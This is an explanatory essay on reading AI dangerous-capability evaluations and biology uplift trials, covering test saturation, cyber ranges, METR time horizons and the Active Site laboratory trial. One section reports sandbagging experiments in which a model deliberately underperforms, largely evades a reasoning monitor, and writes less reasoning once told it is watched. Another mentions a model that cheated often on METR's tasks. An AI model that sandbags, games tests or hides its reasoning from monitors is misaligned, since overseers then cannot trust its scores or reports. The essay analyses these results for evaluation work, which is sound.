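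Failing a capability test can be much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model able to guide a novice all the way to a weapon has a 95 percent chance of passing. A model that can't still has a 60 percent chance, because answering questions is easier than guiding a person through months of work. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and raises the probability that the model has this ability from 10 percent to 15 percent. A fail has a ratio of 0.05/0.40, or 0.125, and lowers the probability from 10 percent to 1.4 percent.

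A test loses this advantage when it saturates. As models improve, more harmless ones pass, and the 60 percent climbs towards 100. Passing then means almost nothing, and new models no longer fail, which was the informative result.

Biology tests reached this point early. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public multiple-choice tests of biological risk and found that most had saturated quickly. Models mostly scored below human experts on them in early 2023 and now clearly exceeded them. Epoch AI named the virology test as an exception, and at 61 percent it can still be used to rank models. But it has been of little use for ruling out danger for almost two years, because every model in the table above, starting with o1 in December 2024, has passed OpenAI's threshold of 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

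OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could help novices make known biological weapons. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the threshold on three, and OpenAI may drop two of those because they are saturated. On the fourth, which requires written corrections to published laboratory procedures, the model scored at most 45 percent, below the threshold of 54 percent. As a precaution, OpenAI still treated the model as having reached its High level, and noted that laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

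Harder tests can still rule out an ability. Four other tests concern the Critical level, at which a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, and Astra fell short on all of them. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package, a skill useful in gene therapy. Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.600 and about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. On the other three tests, OpenAI also ran a version of Astra trained not to refuse, which fell short too. These results are decent evidence that Astra can't give an expert that kind of help. The evidence would be stronger if the thresholds were firmer. OpenAI calls them preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

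Saturation can also hide progress. Some commentators doubted that Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI traced part of the confusion to tests on which both models were already close to the maximum, and found that Mythos Preview had a large lead on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. However, GPT-5.5 did better on ExploitGym's Linux kernel tasks, the hardest group, solving 22 to Mythos Preview's 12.

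### Tests closer to whole tasks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which an AI agent attempts an entire attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds ranges of increasing difficulty. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no attack route planted by the designers. GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it, but on 1 December the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two Astra models had solved it in every completed run, without human help.

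EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical fault stopped its twelfth. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78 percent, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so it is reliable on this network. But the institute used the same network for all twelve runs, so the results don't measure how often the model would get into a different one.

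The conditions also favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A company with a good security team might have noticed the intrusion, since even the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. But that run cost only about $50 in computing, so an attacker who faced neither safeguards nor a security team could afford to try many times.

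I would be a mistake to dismiss the result on those grounds.

GPT-5.6 Sol, released only a few months earlier, also faced no defenders and failed every time. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". The institute now needs a harder range to measure the next model.

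Other testers found a similar jump with clearer limits. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's staff watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Greater effort may explain some of the difference. OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once, and the browser attack took 29 hours against a build that lacked some protections, then another 12 hours against the official release.

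Whole-task tests in biology are less like the real task. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that leading models approached or exceeded experts on biology tests, but most of that evidence concerns knowledge. SecureBio now also has agents rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them. It found that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reached between 78 and 107 percent of the original tools' performance. Rebuilding a tool is a complete piece of research, but it happens entirely on a computer. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer test in which the model works through a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms, but this doesn't test the physical work either.

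### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures models by the length of the tasks they can finish. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, which is much less reliable than most employers would want.

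The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. The horizon has clearly grown, but the latest figures are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks that long, and for many of them it has to estimate how long a person would take.

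The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its task set and recalculated its earlier results. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth per year from tenfold to seventeenfold, although the models had not changed.

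A critique on the forum LessWrong, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, objected that the intervals are too wide to separate models whose abilities obviously differ. The Opus 4.6 interval supports this, since its top is about 12 times its bottom. That is 3.6 doublings, or nearly eleven months of progress at the faster rate. A single new point on METR's chart therefore can't show that progress has suddenly sped up or stalled, though a run of points over several years can show the trend. One reply pointed out that METR had tried running models in their developers' own coding tools and found no significant difference. Another explained that building long tasks is slow and the existing set had taken several researcher-years.

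Cheating by models is a newer problem. METR said that none of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol was "a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities (quoted in the newsletter *Five Things*, July 2026). Sol had cheated so often that the result depended on how METR treated the cheating. Anyone who quotes a precise horizon for Sol is leaving out this caveat.

### Models that recognise tests or hold back

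Models are getting better at recognising tests. This matters most for tests of conduct, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently elsewhere. In a capability test, the worry is that a model will underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by instructing it to do so. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A second AI system monitored the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

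These results show what Astra can do when instructed, and are not evidence that it underperforms on its own initiative. When OpenAI told it to underperform deliberately and mentioned the monitor, but didn't ask it to hide anything, the monitor did about as well as before. The results were less reassuring in another experiment, where OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. Just learning that a monitor was reading its reasoning made Astra write much less of it down, though a monitor that could also see its actions still caught every attack.

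The AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve mathematics problems at a time horizon of about 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although it warned that leaked problems might have inflated the figure. A model that can reason more without writing it out gives monitors less to read. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

Sandbagging mainly weakens reassuring results, because it can only lower a score. In the earlier invented example, a dangerous model had a 95 percent chance of passing the test. If the possibility that it hides its ability reduces that chance to 70 percent, a fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. A fail then lowers a 10 percent suspicion to only 7.7 percent, instead of 1.4 percent. Astra's record scores on cyber tests make it unlikely that the model hides all its dangerous abilities, but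 it could still be sandbagging in another field, such as biology, where it fell short on the tests.

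## Read an uplift trial

A model can outscore virologists on written laboratory problems and still be of little use to a beginner in the lab. An uplift trial directly tests whether AI helps people do a task, by comparing participants who have AI access with a control group that doesn't. The organisers assign participants to the groups at random, because if people chose for themselves, the most motivated might all pick AI, and nobody could tell whether their results came from the model or from their motivation.

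In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran such a trial in a wet lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It was then the largest public trial of its kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.)

### The design of the Active Site trial

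The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and about four-fifths were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial lasted eight weeks and had 39 four-hour sessions, so each participant could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory.

The AI group could use any of the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The internet group had search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers, but the network blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Nobody in either group could post questions on a forum or email an expert. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before the assignment.

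The trial's five tasks together imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants practised measuring small volumes of liquid, then attempted three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The fifth task was to measure a quantity of genetic material. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

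Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the groups together, so the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The participants knew their own group, which is unavoidable when the treatment is a chatbot, and this could have affected how hard they tried. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions. The main analysis kept them in their original groups, because removing them could have upset the balance that random assignment creates.

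### Risk ratio, absolute difference and interval

Hong and colleagues chose in advance to use success at all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The risk ratio is the AI group's rate divided by the other group's. Here it is 5.2/6.6, or 0.79, so the AI group was about a fifth less likely to finish. (In statistics, "risk" means the probability of any outcome, including a good one.) The absolute difference is the AI group's rate minus the other group's, or −1.4 percentage points.

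The risk ratio and the absolute difference can give very different impressions of the same effect. If AI raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the risk ratio is 2, but only one more person in every 1,000 succeeds. If it raises the rate from 40 to 50 percent, the ratio is only 1.25, but 100 more people in every 1,000 succeed. A good report gives both measures and the rates behind them.

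It should also give a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. This table shows all the trial's main results with 95 percent intervals.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
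| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

The last task has the largest risk ratio, 1.58, with a gap of three people (eight against five). Cell culture has a smaller ratio but a larger gap of 11 people (53 against 42). Every interval in the table includes no effect (a ratio of 1 or a difference of 0).

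The result for the core tasks had a P value of 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76 percent of the time. The data therefore give no sign that AI helped people finish, but they don't show that it held anyone back either. Active Site wrote in its summary that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". If two more people in the AI group had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and a headline could have reported an 18 percent increase.

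### Planned and unplanned analyses

Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome publicly before participants started work. They registered the detailed analysis plan later, during the trial but before they learned who was in which group. That plan covered the separate tasks, the time people took to succeed and most comparisons between types of participant.

The researchers also replaced the statistical test they had first chosen, because it works poorly when few people succeed, and after the trial they lowered the pass mark for virus production. They made both changes before seeing the results for each group, so they could not have known which group a lower pass mark would favour. If they had already seen those results, the changes would be suspicious.

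The most promising planned result for AI was in cell culture, where P was 0.059, just missing the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of the others, and P was 0.025. Quoting only this second result would be wrong, because people decide whether to keep attending after they are assigned to a group. Having AI could influence that decision, so the groups that remained are no longer a random split. The trial also tested four separate tasks after the warm-up, which raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19 percent if the tests are independent. Still, the AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts, so AI probably did help with this task.

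Experts disagree about how strict to be with such borderline results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the significance cut-off for new causal claims at 0.005, which neither cell culture figure comes close to. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want safety researchers to be more lenient than usual, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. A borderline result justifies an easy precaution, but not claiming that chatbots turn novices into competent cell biologists.

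The figure people are most likely to quote in support of uplift came from an unplanned analysis. So few people finished the core tasks that Hong and colleagues afterwards built a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a "typical" task of this sort 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 percent chance that the true value lies in this range.) Under the model, the probability of any benefit was about 85 percent.

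The 1.42 is a prediction for a task outside the trial, not for the core sequence. For the sequence, the same model gave 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The raw data gave 0.79, so pooling turned an apparent disadvantage into an apparent benefit. Pooling is legitimate in principle, since AI users did better on four of the five tasks, which is a reason to think their slightly lower completion rate was bad luck. But the estimate rests partly on tasks outside the core sequence, including the warm-up, and on a model the researchers chose after seeing the data. Other models they tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

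They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them, all but the final step of DNA assembly. These steps are closer to four pieces of evidence than to 22, because they are far from independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead. The result is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent coin tosses, where the chance of at least 21 landing on the same chosen side is about 1 in 180,000.

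The choice of steps also matters. Ten people in each group reached the planned halfway mark for virus production. The later breakdown used an easier mark, on which the AI group did better. The finding still suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, but this is a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

### What "no significant difference" means here

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 percent power, assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Far fewer people in both groups finished, so the trial could reliably detect only a very large proportional change.

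A standard approximation shows how large the true difference must be. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, and each group has n people, the standard error of the difference is √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n]. For a one-sided test at the 5 percent level to have 80 percent power, the true difference must be about 2.49 standard errors. With about 76 people per group and 6.6 percent success in the internet group, the AI group's rate would have to be about 20 percent. The standard error would then be 5.4 points, and 2.49 × 5.4 is about 13.4, the gap between the two rates. The test Hong and colleagues used is somewhat more conservative, so the required rate is probably a little higher.

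AI would therefore have had to triple the success rate for the trial to be likely to detect the effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. On the same approximation as before, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate itself would need about 250 people in each group.

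Before a trial has results, its power describes what it can be expected to detect. Afterwards, the interval is more informative. The interval for the core tasks runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points, so a gain of more than about 7 points fits the data poorly. The planners had assumed a gain of 21.6 points, which is far outside the interval. A doubling is still possible, since the interval for the risk ratio goes up to 2.62.

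The internet group's true rate is also uncertain, and the highest ratios are plausible mainly if that rate is below 6.6 percent. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 2.62 by 6.6 percent and conclude that 17 percent of novices might succeed with AI.

"No significant difference" here means that mid-2025 models probably did not produce a very large increase in the number of novices who could finish, though they may have had some effect. The 95 percent interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 2 to 13 percent, which contradicts a claim that at least a fifth of novices would finish with AI, at twice the internet-only rate. The results are consistent with AI raising the success rate by half, and also with AI having no effect.

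Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests as a better way to support a reassuring conclusion. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If Hong and colleagues had set this margin at 10 points either way, their result would have passed, because the whole interval lies within it, but it would have failed with a margin of 5 points. Since the choice of margin changes the outcome, nobody can make it fairly after seeing the interval.

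The margin also determines whether the trial was too small. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a study should have at least 95 percent power to detect a fivefold increase. The Active Site trial had about a 99 percent chance of detecting a fivefold increase, from 6.6 to 33 percent, but it was underpowered to detect a doubling. It is therefore wrong to dismiss the trial as too small to show anything, or to cite it as proof that chatbots don't help.

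In the internet group, 5 of 76 novices completed all three core tasks in eight weeks without any AI. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how many could. A risk ratio of 2 would be much more worrying from this starting point than from a success rate near zero.

### Reasons the real effect may be larger or smaller

The trial's most obvious limit is the age of the models. It is good evidence about mid-2025 models but much weaker evidence about today's, which score much higher on the Virology Capabilities Test. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the trial's transcripts, found that the models often gave wrong advice on points that newer ones get right.

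Participants may also have failed to get the best out of the models they had. A trial like this measures the model and its user together, and these users had four hours of training, while a determined attacker might spend months learning to use AI well. Hong and colleagues found that 40 percent of participants never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. The researchers could count uploads only for OpenAI's and Google's models, so the true share may be lower.

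The trial provides little evidence that better use of AI would have changed the outcome. People who used AI more heavily were not clearly more successful at cell culture, and neither were those who uploaded more images. These comparisons are weak, because participants chose how much to use AI and those who were struggling may have asked for more help. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

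With a longer time limit, the gap between the groups might have grown or shrunk. AI users were further along on most steps, so they might have completed more sequences with another two months. But if AI mainly saves time, the internet group might have caught up.

Some features of the trial probably made AI look more useful than it would be to a real attacker. The models had no safety classifiers, which someone using the ordinary versions would have to get past. The control group couldn't ask a human for advice, though many real novices could, and this may have lowered the baseline success rate.

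Other features made the work easier for both groups. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to find suppliers or set anything up. Hong and colleagues simplified some of the tasks and never asked participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The virus was harmless and, according to Active Site, easier to build than influenza. Even 5 percent is therefore too high an estimate of how many novices could build a dangerous virus. The implications for uplift are less clear. If AI is good at finding suppliers and planning a project, leaving those parts out hid some of its benefit, but if it is useless for them, real uplift would be smaller than in the trial.

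The trial also covers only one kind of threat, a novice working alone on known laboratory procedures. A team of experts trying to design something new would need different help, so we can infer little about them from a result for undergraduates. The trial tests the link between capability and only a small part of the execution stage in the risk pathway.

### Cost and timing

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, set out five lessons from it in an essay for METR. The first is that good trials are too slow for commercial release schedules. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while this trial took four people more than a year of focused work. Four new frontier models came out during the trial's eight weeks in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues gave participants two of them, GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for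 the last few days.

Adding models midway kept the trial closer to what people could use, but it also means the result can't be attributed to any one model. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends keeping the same model version throughout a study. This makes the result easier to interpret, but it also goes out of date sooner.

Righetti proposes separate trials, perhaps two a year, alongside the quick tests that companies run on every model. The trials would show whether high scores on those tests still correspond to real help in a laboratory. He accepts that a model might be on sale for months before a trial shows that it needs stronger safeguards. That delay is tolerable only if the developer can still add them, so the proposal doesn't work for open-weight models. It also fails if the possible harm in the meantime is too great. Righetti therefore wants companies to build and test safeguards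 before any trial shows an urgent need.

The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between Righetti's figures for two biology tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (about $0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run a trial. He adds that most of the costs are fixed, which makes it simple to give participants another model. But measuring that model's effect separately would require another group of participants, and a large one if the expected effect is small. He gives the example of a future trial finding a larger uplift of 15 percentage points, which is close to the smallest gain that a trial of this size can reliably detect.

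To keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how test scores relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Trials would serve as spot checks. Such a formula needs many comparable trials to be reliable, and at two trials a year, collecting enough would be very slow.

The other idea is a shorter trial, like the pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which each person spent eight hours on the same programming problem with one of two AI models. This design can quickly compare a new model with an old one. It can't replace weeks of laboratory work, and because everyone had AI, it doesn't show how much better people do with AI than without it.

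### What developers should publish

Vaccaro and colleagues ask developers to include three scores in the safety documents that accompany new models: one for people working alone, one for the AI working alone and one for people working with AI. They also ask for uplift ratios and confidence intervals. The people working alone should have the internet and other ordinary tools.

The AI-only score shows whether people and the model achieve more together than either does alone. If the model alone scores 80 percent on a planning task and people using it also score 80 percent, they may simply be copying its answers. The Active Site trial had no AI-only score, and a chatbot could not have done the physical work alone. It could have done the planning steps, which would have helped show whether failures came from bad advice or from mistakes in the physical work.

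The uplift ratio is the score with AI divided by the score without it. Vaccaro and colleagues like it because it allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring systems, but equal ratios don't mean equal danger. A ratio of 2 for marks on a written plan doesn't represent the same danger as a ratio of 2 for completed laboratory work. The ratio also becomes infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has given people a wholly new ability, but in a small trial it may be very weak evidence. If none of ten people succeed without AI and one of ten succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite because of a single person. Developers should therefore publish the number of people and successes in each group, so that anyone can calculate the absolute difference.

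Many published results lack even these basics. Vaccaro and colleagues listed nine public evaluations of harmful uplift, most of them by AI companies. Four did not report how many people took part, and only one released its data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says that only Anthropic runs uplift trials with biology experts, and that outsiders cannot replicate them.

Other proposals fill gaps in the list. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls for reporting results separately by user group and level of expertise, since an average could hide a large effect on the people who matter most. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks which version of the model was tested, whether its safeguards were on and whether the graders knew whose work they were marking. It is mainly meant for tests without human participants,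 but these questions also apply to trials.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) concluded after a small pilot that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies. They would rather describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators are not yet making yes-or-no decisions that depend on a single figure. The Active Site transcripts partly support this view, because they showed where the models gave bad advice and the success rates did not. But several companies have already tied stronger safeguards to whether a model gives novices "significant" or "meaningful" help. To judge that, researchers need a control group that shows how people would have done without the chatbot, not just a description of how they used it.

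## Compare uplift studies that disagree

Two studies from February 2026 appear to contradict each other. Hong and colleagues found that AI made almost no difference to how many novices completed a sequence of laboratory tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that on biology tasks done on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. Both teams used leading models from mid-2025 and compared AI users with people who had only the internet.

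The laboratory result was more surprising. The median forecaster had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group to finish, well above the actual rates. In his essay for METR, Righetti wrote that several people then lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. How long those estimates stay valid depends on why AI helped so little. A better model could remove the obstacle within months if novices failed because the models gave bad advice, but it might change very little if they failed because they were clumsy at the bench.

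### What the 4.16 measures

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices in two groups. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and spent two months answering written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a technical background and could program. Each usually did one long problem, either with or without AI, and had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems.

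The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each group. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, which is a large effect, though the novices still got more than four-fifths of the work wrong. From a starting accuracy of 5 percent, the odds ratio's 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to a final accuracy between 12 and 27 percent.

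Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two studies. When both results are expressed as ratios of success rates, Zhang and colleagues' interval starts at about 2.4, and the interval for the core laboratory tasks ends at 2.62. The intervals barely overlap, so one true effect could explain both results only if the two estimates were far off in opposite directions.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, while expert virologists scored 22.2 percent. AI-assisted novices beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This comparison probably overstates how well the novices did relative to experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and Zhang and colleagues designed the study to give novices ample time.

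AI showed no benefit on one of the eight test sets, a long virology design problem. People with AI averaged 53.4 percent and people without it 58.2 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for the problem, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had less to add because people only had to read the information, not find it. The result is shaky, since the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If their explanation is right, much of AI's value to a novice comes from finding the right source.

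In the same study, 89.6 percent of AI users gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that safeguards hardly hinder misuse in realistic situations. The figure is easy to misquote because it comes from what participants wrote about their work, and anyone who didn't mention difficulty was counted as having none. The tasks were also test questions, and a model may have answered many of them because they looked like ordinary biology.

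### Hands-on skill, poor use and wrong advice

The obvious explanation for the conflict is hands-on skill. A chatbot can help someone answer a written question, but it can't do the physical work needed to produce a working sample in a laboratory.

The Active Site trial suggests that this explanation is incomplete, because it predicts that AI would help least with the most physical work. AI users had their clearest advantage in cell culture, which depends on careful handling over many days. They had no advantage in DNA assembly, although that task begins with a puzzle that people can solve entirely on a computer. In the transcripts, Hong and colleagues saw that the models could give participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often gave wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly. AI users first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups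 requested the right ones at similar rates.

A second possibility is that people used the models poorly, and Zhang and colleagues found good evidence for this. On a molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49.2 percent, experts 32.5 percent and novices with AI 25.3 percent. On LAB-Bench, AI alone scored 60.5 percent and novices with AI 42.2 percent. Many of these novices would have done better by copying the model's answer. Most (83.1 percent) tried to check what the models told them, and a novice's check can replace a right answer with a wrong one. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

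The gap between AI alone and novices with AI is somewhat inflated, because the best single model scored highest on most tests, and a novice can't know in advance which model that will be. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41.3 percent and the average model scored 41.1 percent. Novices with AI clearly beat the best model on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. However, a few participants had found some of its questions posted in full online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

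Copying also has limited use in a laboratory, because a person still has to carry out a correct plan and loses days on a wrong one. Confidence is a poor guide to whether a plan is correct. In Zhang and colleagues' study, when AI users were 100 percent sure of an answer, they were right only about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for equally confident people without AI.

### The transcript analysis of November 2026

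Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, went back to the Active Site trial to find where people in the AI group had gone wrong. They focused on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose materials from a list, choose a method and then do the physical work.

A lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle under the original coding. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those seemed to have chosen correctly. Only 12 of the 56 (21 percent) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt, and this changed the finding.

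| How far each person in the AI group got | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials with the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right materials and method but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Of these, 12 (41 percent) succeeded and 17 could not carry out the plan. Another 31 of the 65 people who failed had a faulty plan.

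The 41 percent is an upper estimate of how often well-advised novices would succeed. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, the people who chose the right materials may have been more careful than the rest, and those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Counting only each person's last attempt may also raise the figure. Someone who failed through clumsiness with the right materials and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen wrongly and be left out of the 29.

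If all 60 people who requested materials had received a perfect plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32 percent of the AI group, compared with 18 percent of the internet group. Good advice could therefore have turned a null result on this task into a substantial one, although most of the AI group would still have ended up without a working product.

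Participants could choose wrongly because the model gave bad advice, because they misread good advice, or because they left out information the model needed. The transcripts show that both the models and their users contributed to the wrong choices. The mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes and did much worse when questions were poorly posed, as novices' questions often are.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models, given the same problems, no longer made several of these mistakes and handled poor prompts better. This is the best available reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial. But the finding is only about the models' advice, which nobody carried out in a lab. A newer model would not have helped the 17 people who failed with a sound plan if it had given them the same plan.

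### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who think chatbots can't turn novices into weapon makers most often cite tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to write down or teach, such as the feel for when a procedure is going wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill among the significant barriers that remain for non-experts, even where AI has made information easier to get.

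In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that this reassurance lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They arrange the skills by how long people take to learn them. Simple manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Running a whole procedure in order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

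They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Those skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living organisms.

The best reply comes from the Active Site trial. Most participants learned to measure liquids and grow human cells, as Jia and colleagues would predict, but only 9 of the 153 completed all three core tasks, so learning individual techniques did not usually enable them to do the whole job. Degree holders and iGEM students are also weak evidence about someone working alone, because they have teachers.

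The trial doesn't refute Jia and colleagues, because eight weeks is near the low end of their time estimate for running a whole procedure, and a determined person could practise for a year. Their argument depends mainly on the premise that basic skills are enough for the simplest dangerous route. Nobody can publish the full evidence for that premise without publishing the route, so outsiders have to take it partly on trust.

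If people can learn the necessary skills in a few months from videos and practice, then the danger from novices is higher than many people assumed, with or without AI. That doesn't show that AI adds much to the danger, though headlines might draw that conclusion. AI may even have less to add if the base rate is already higher.

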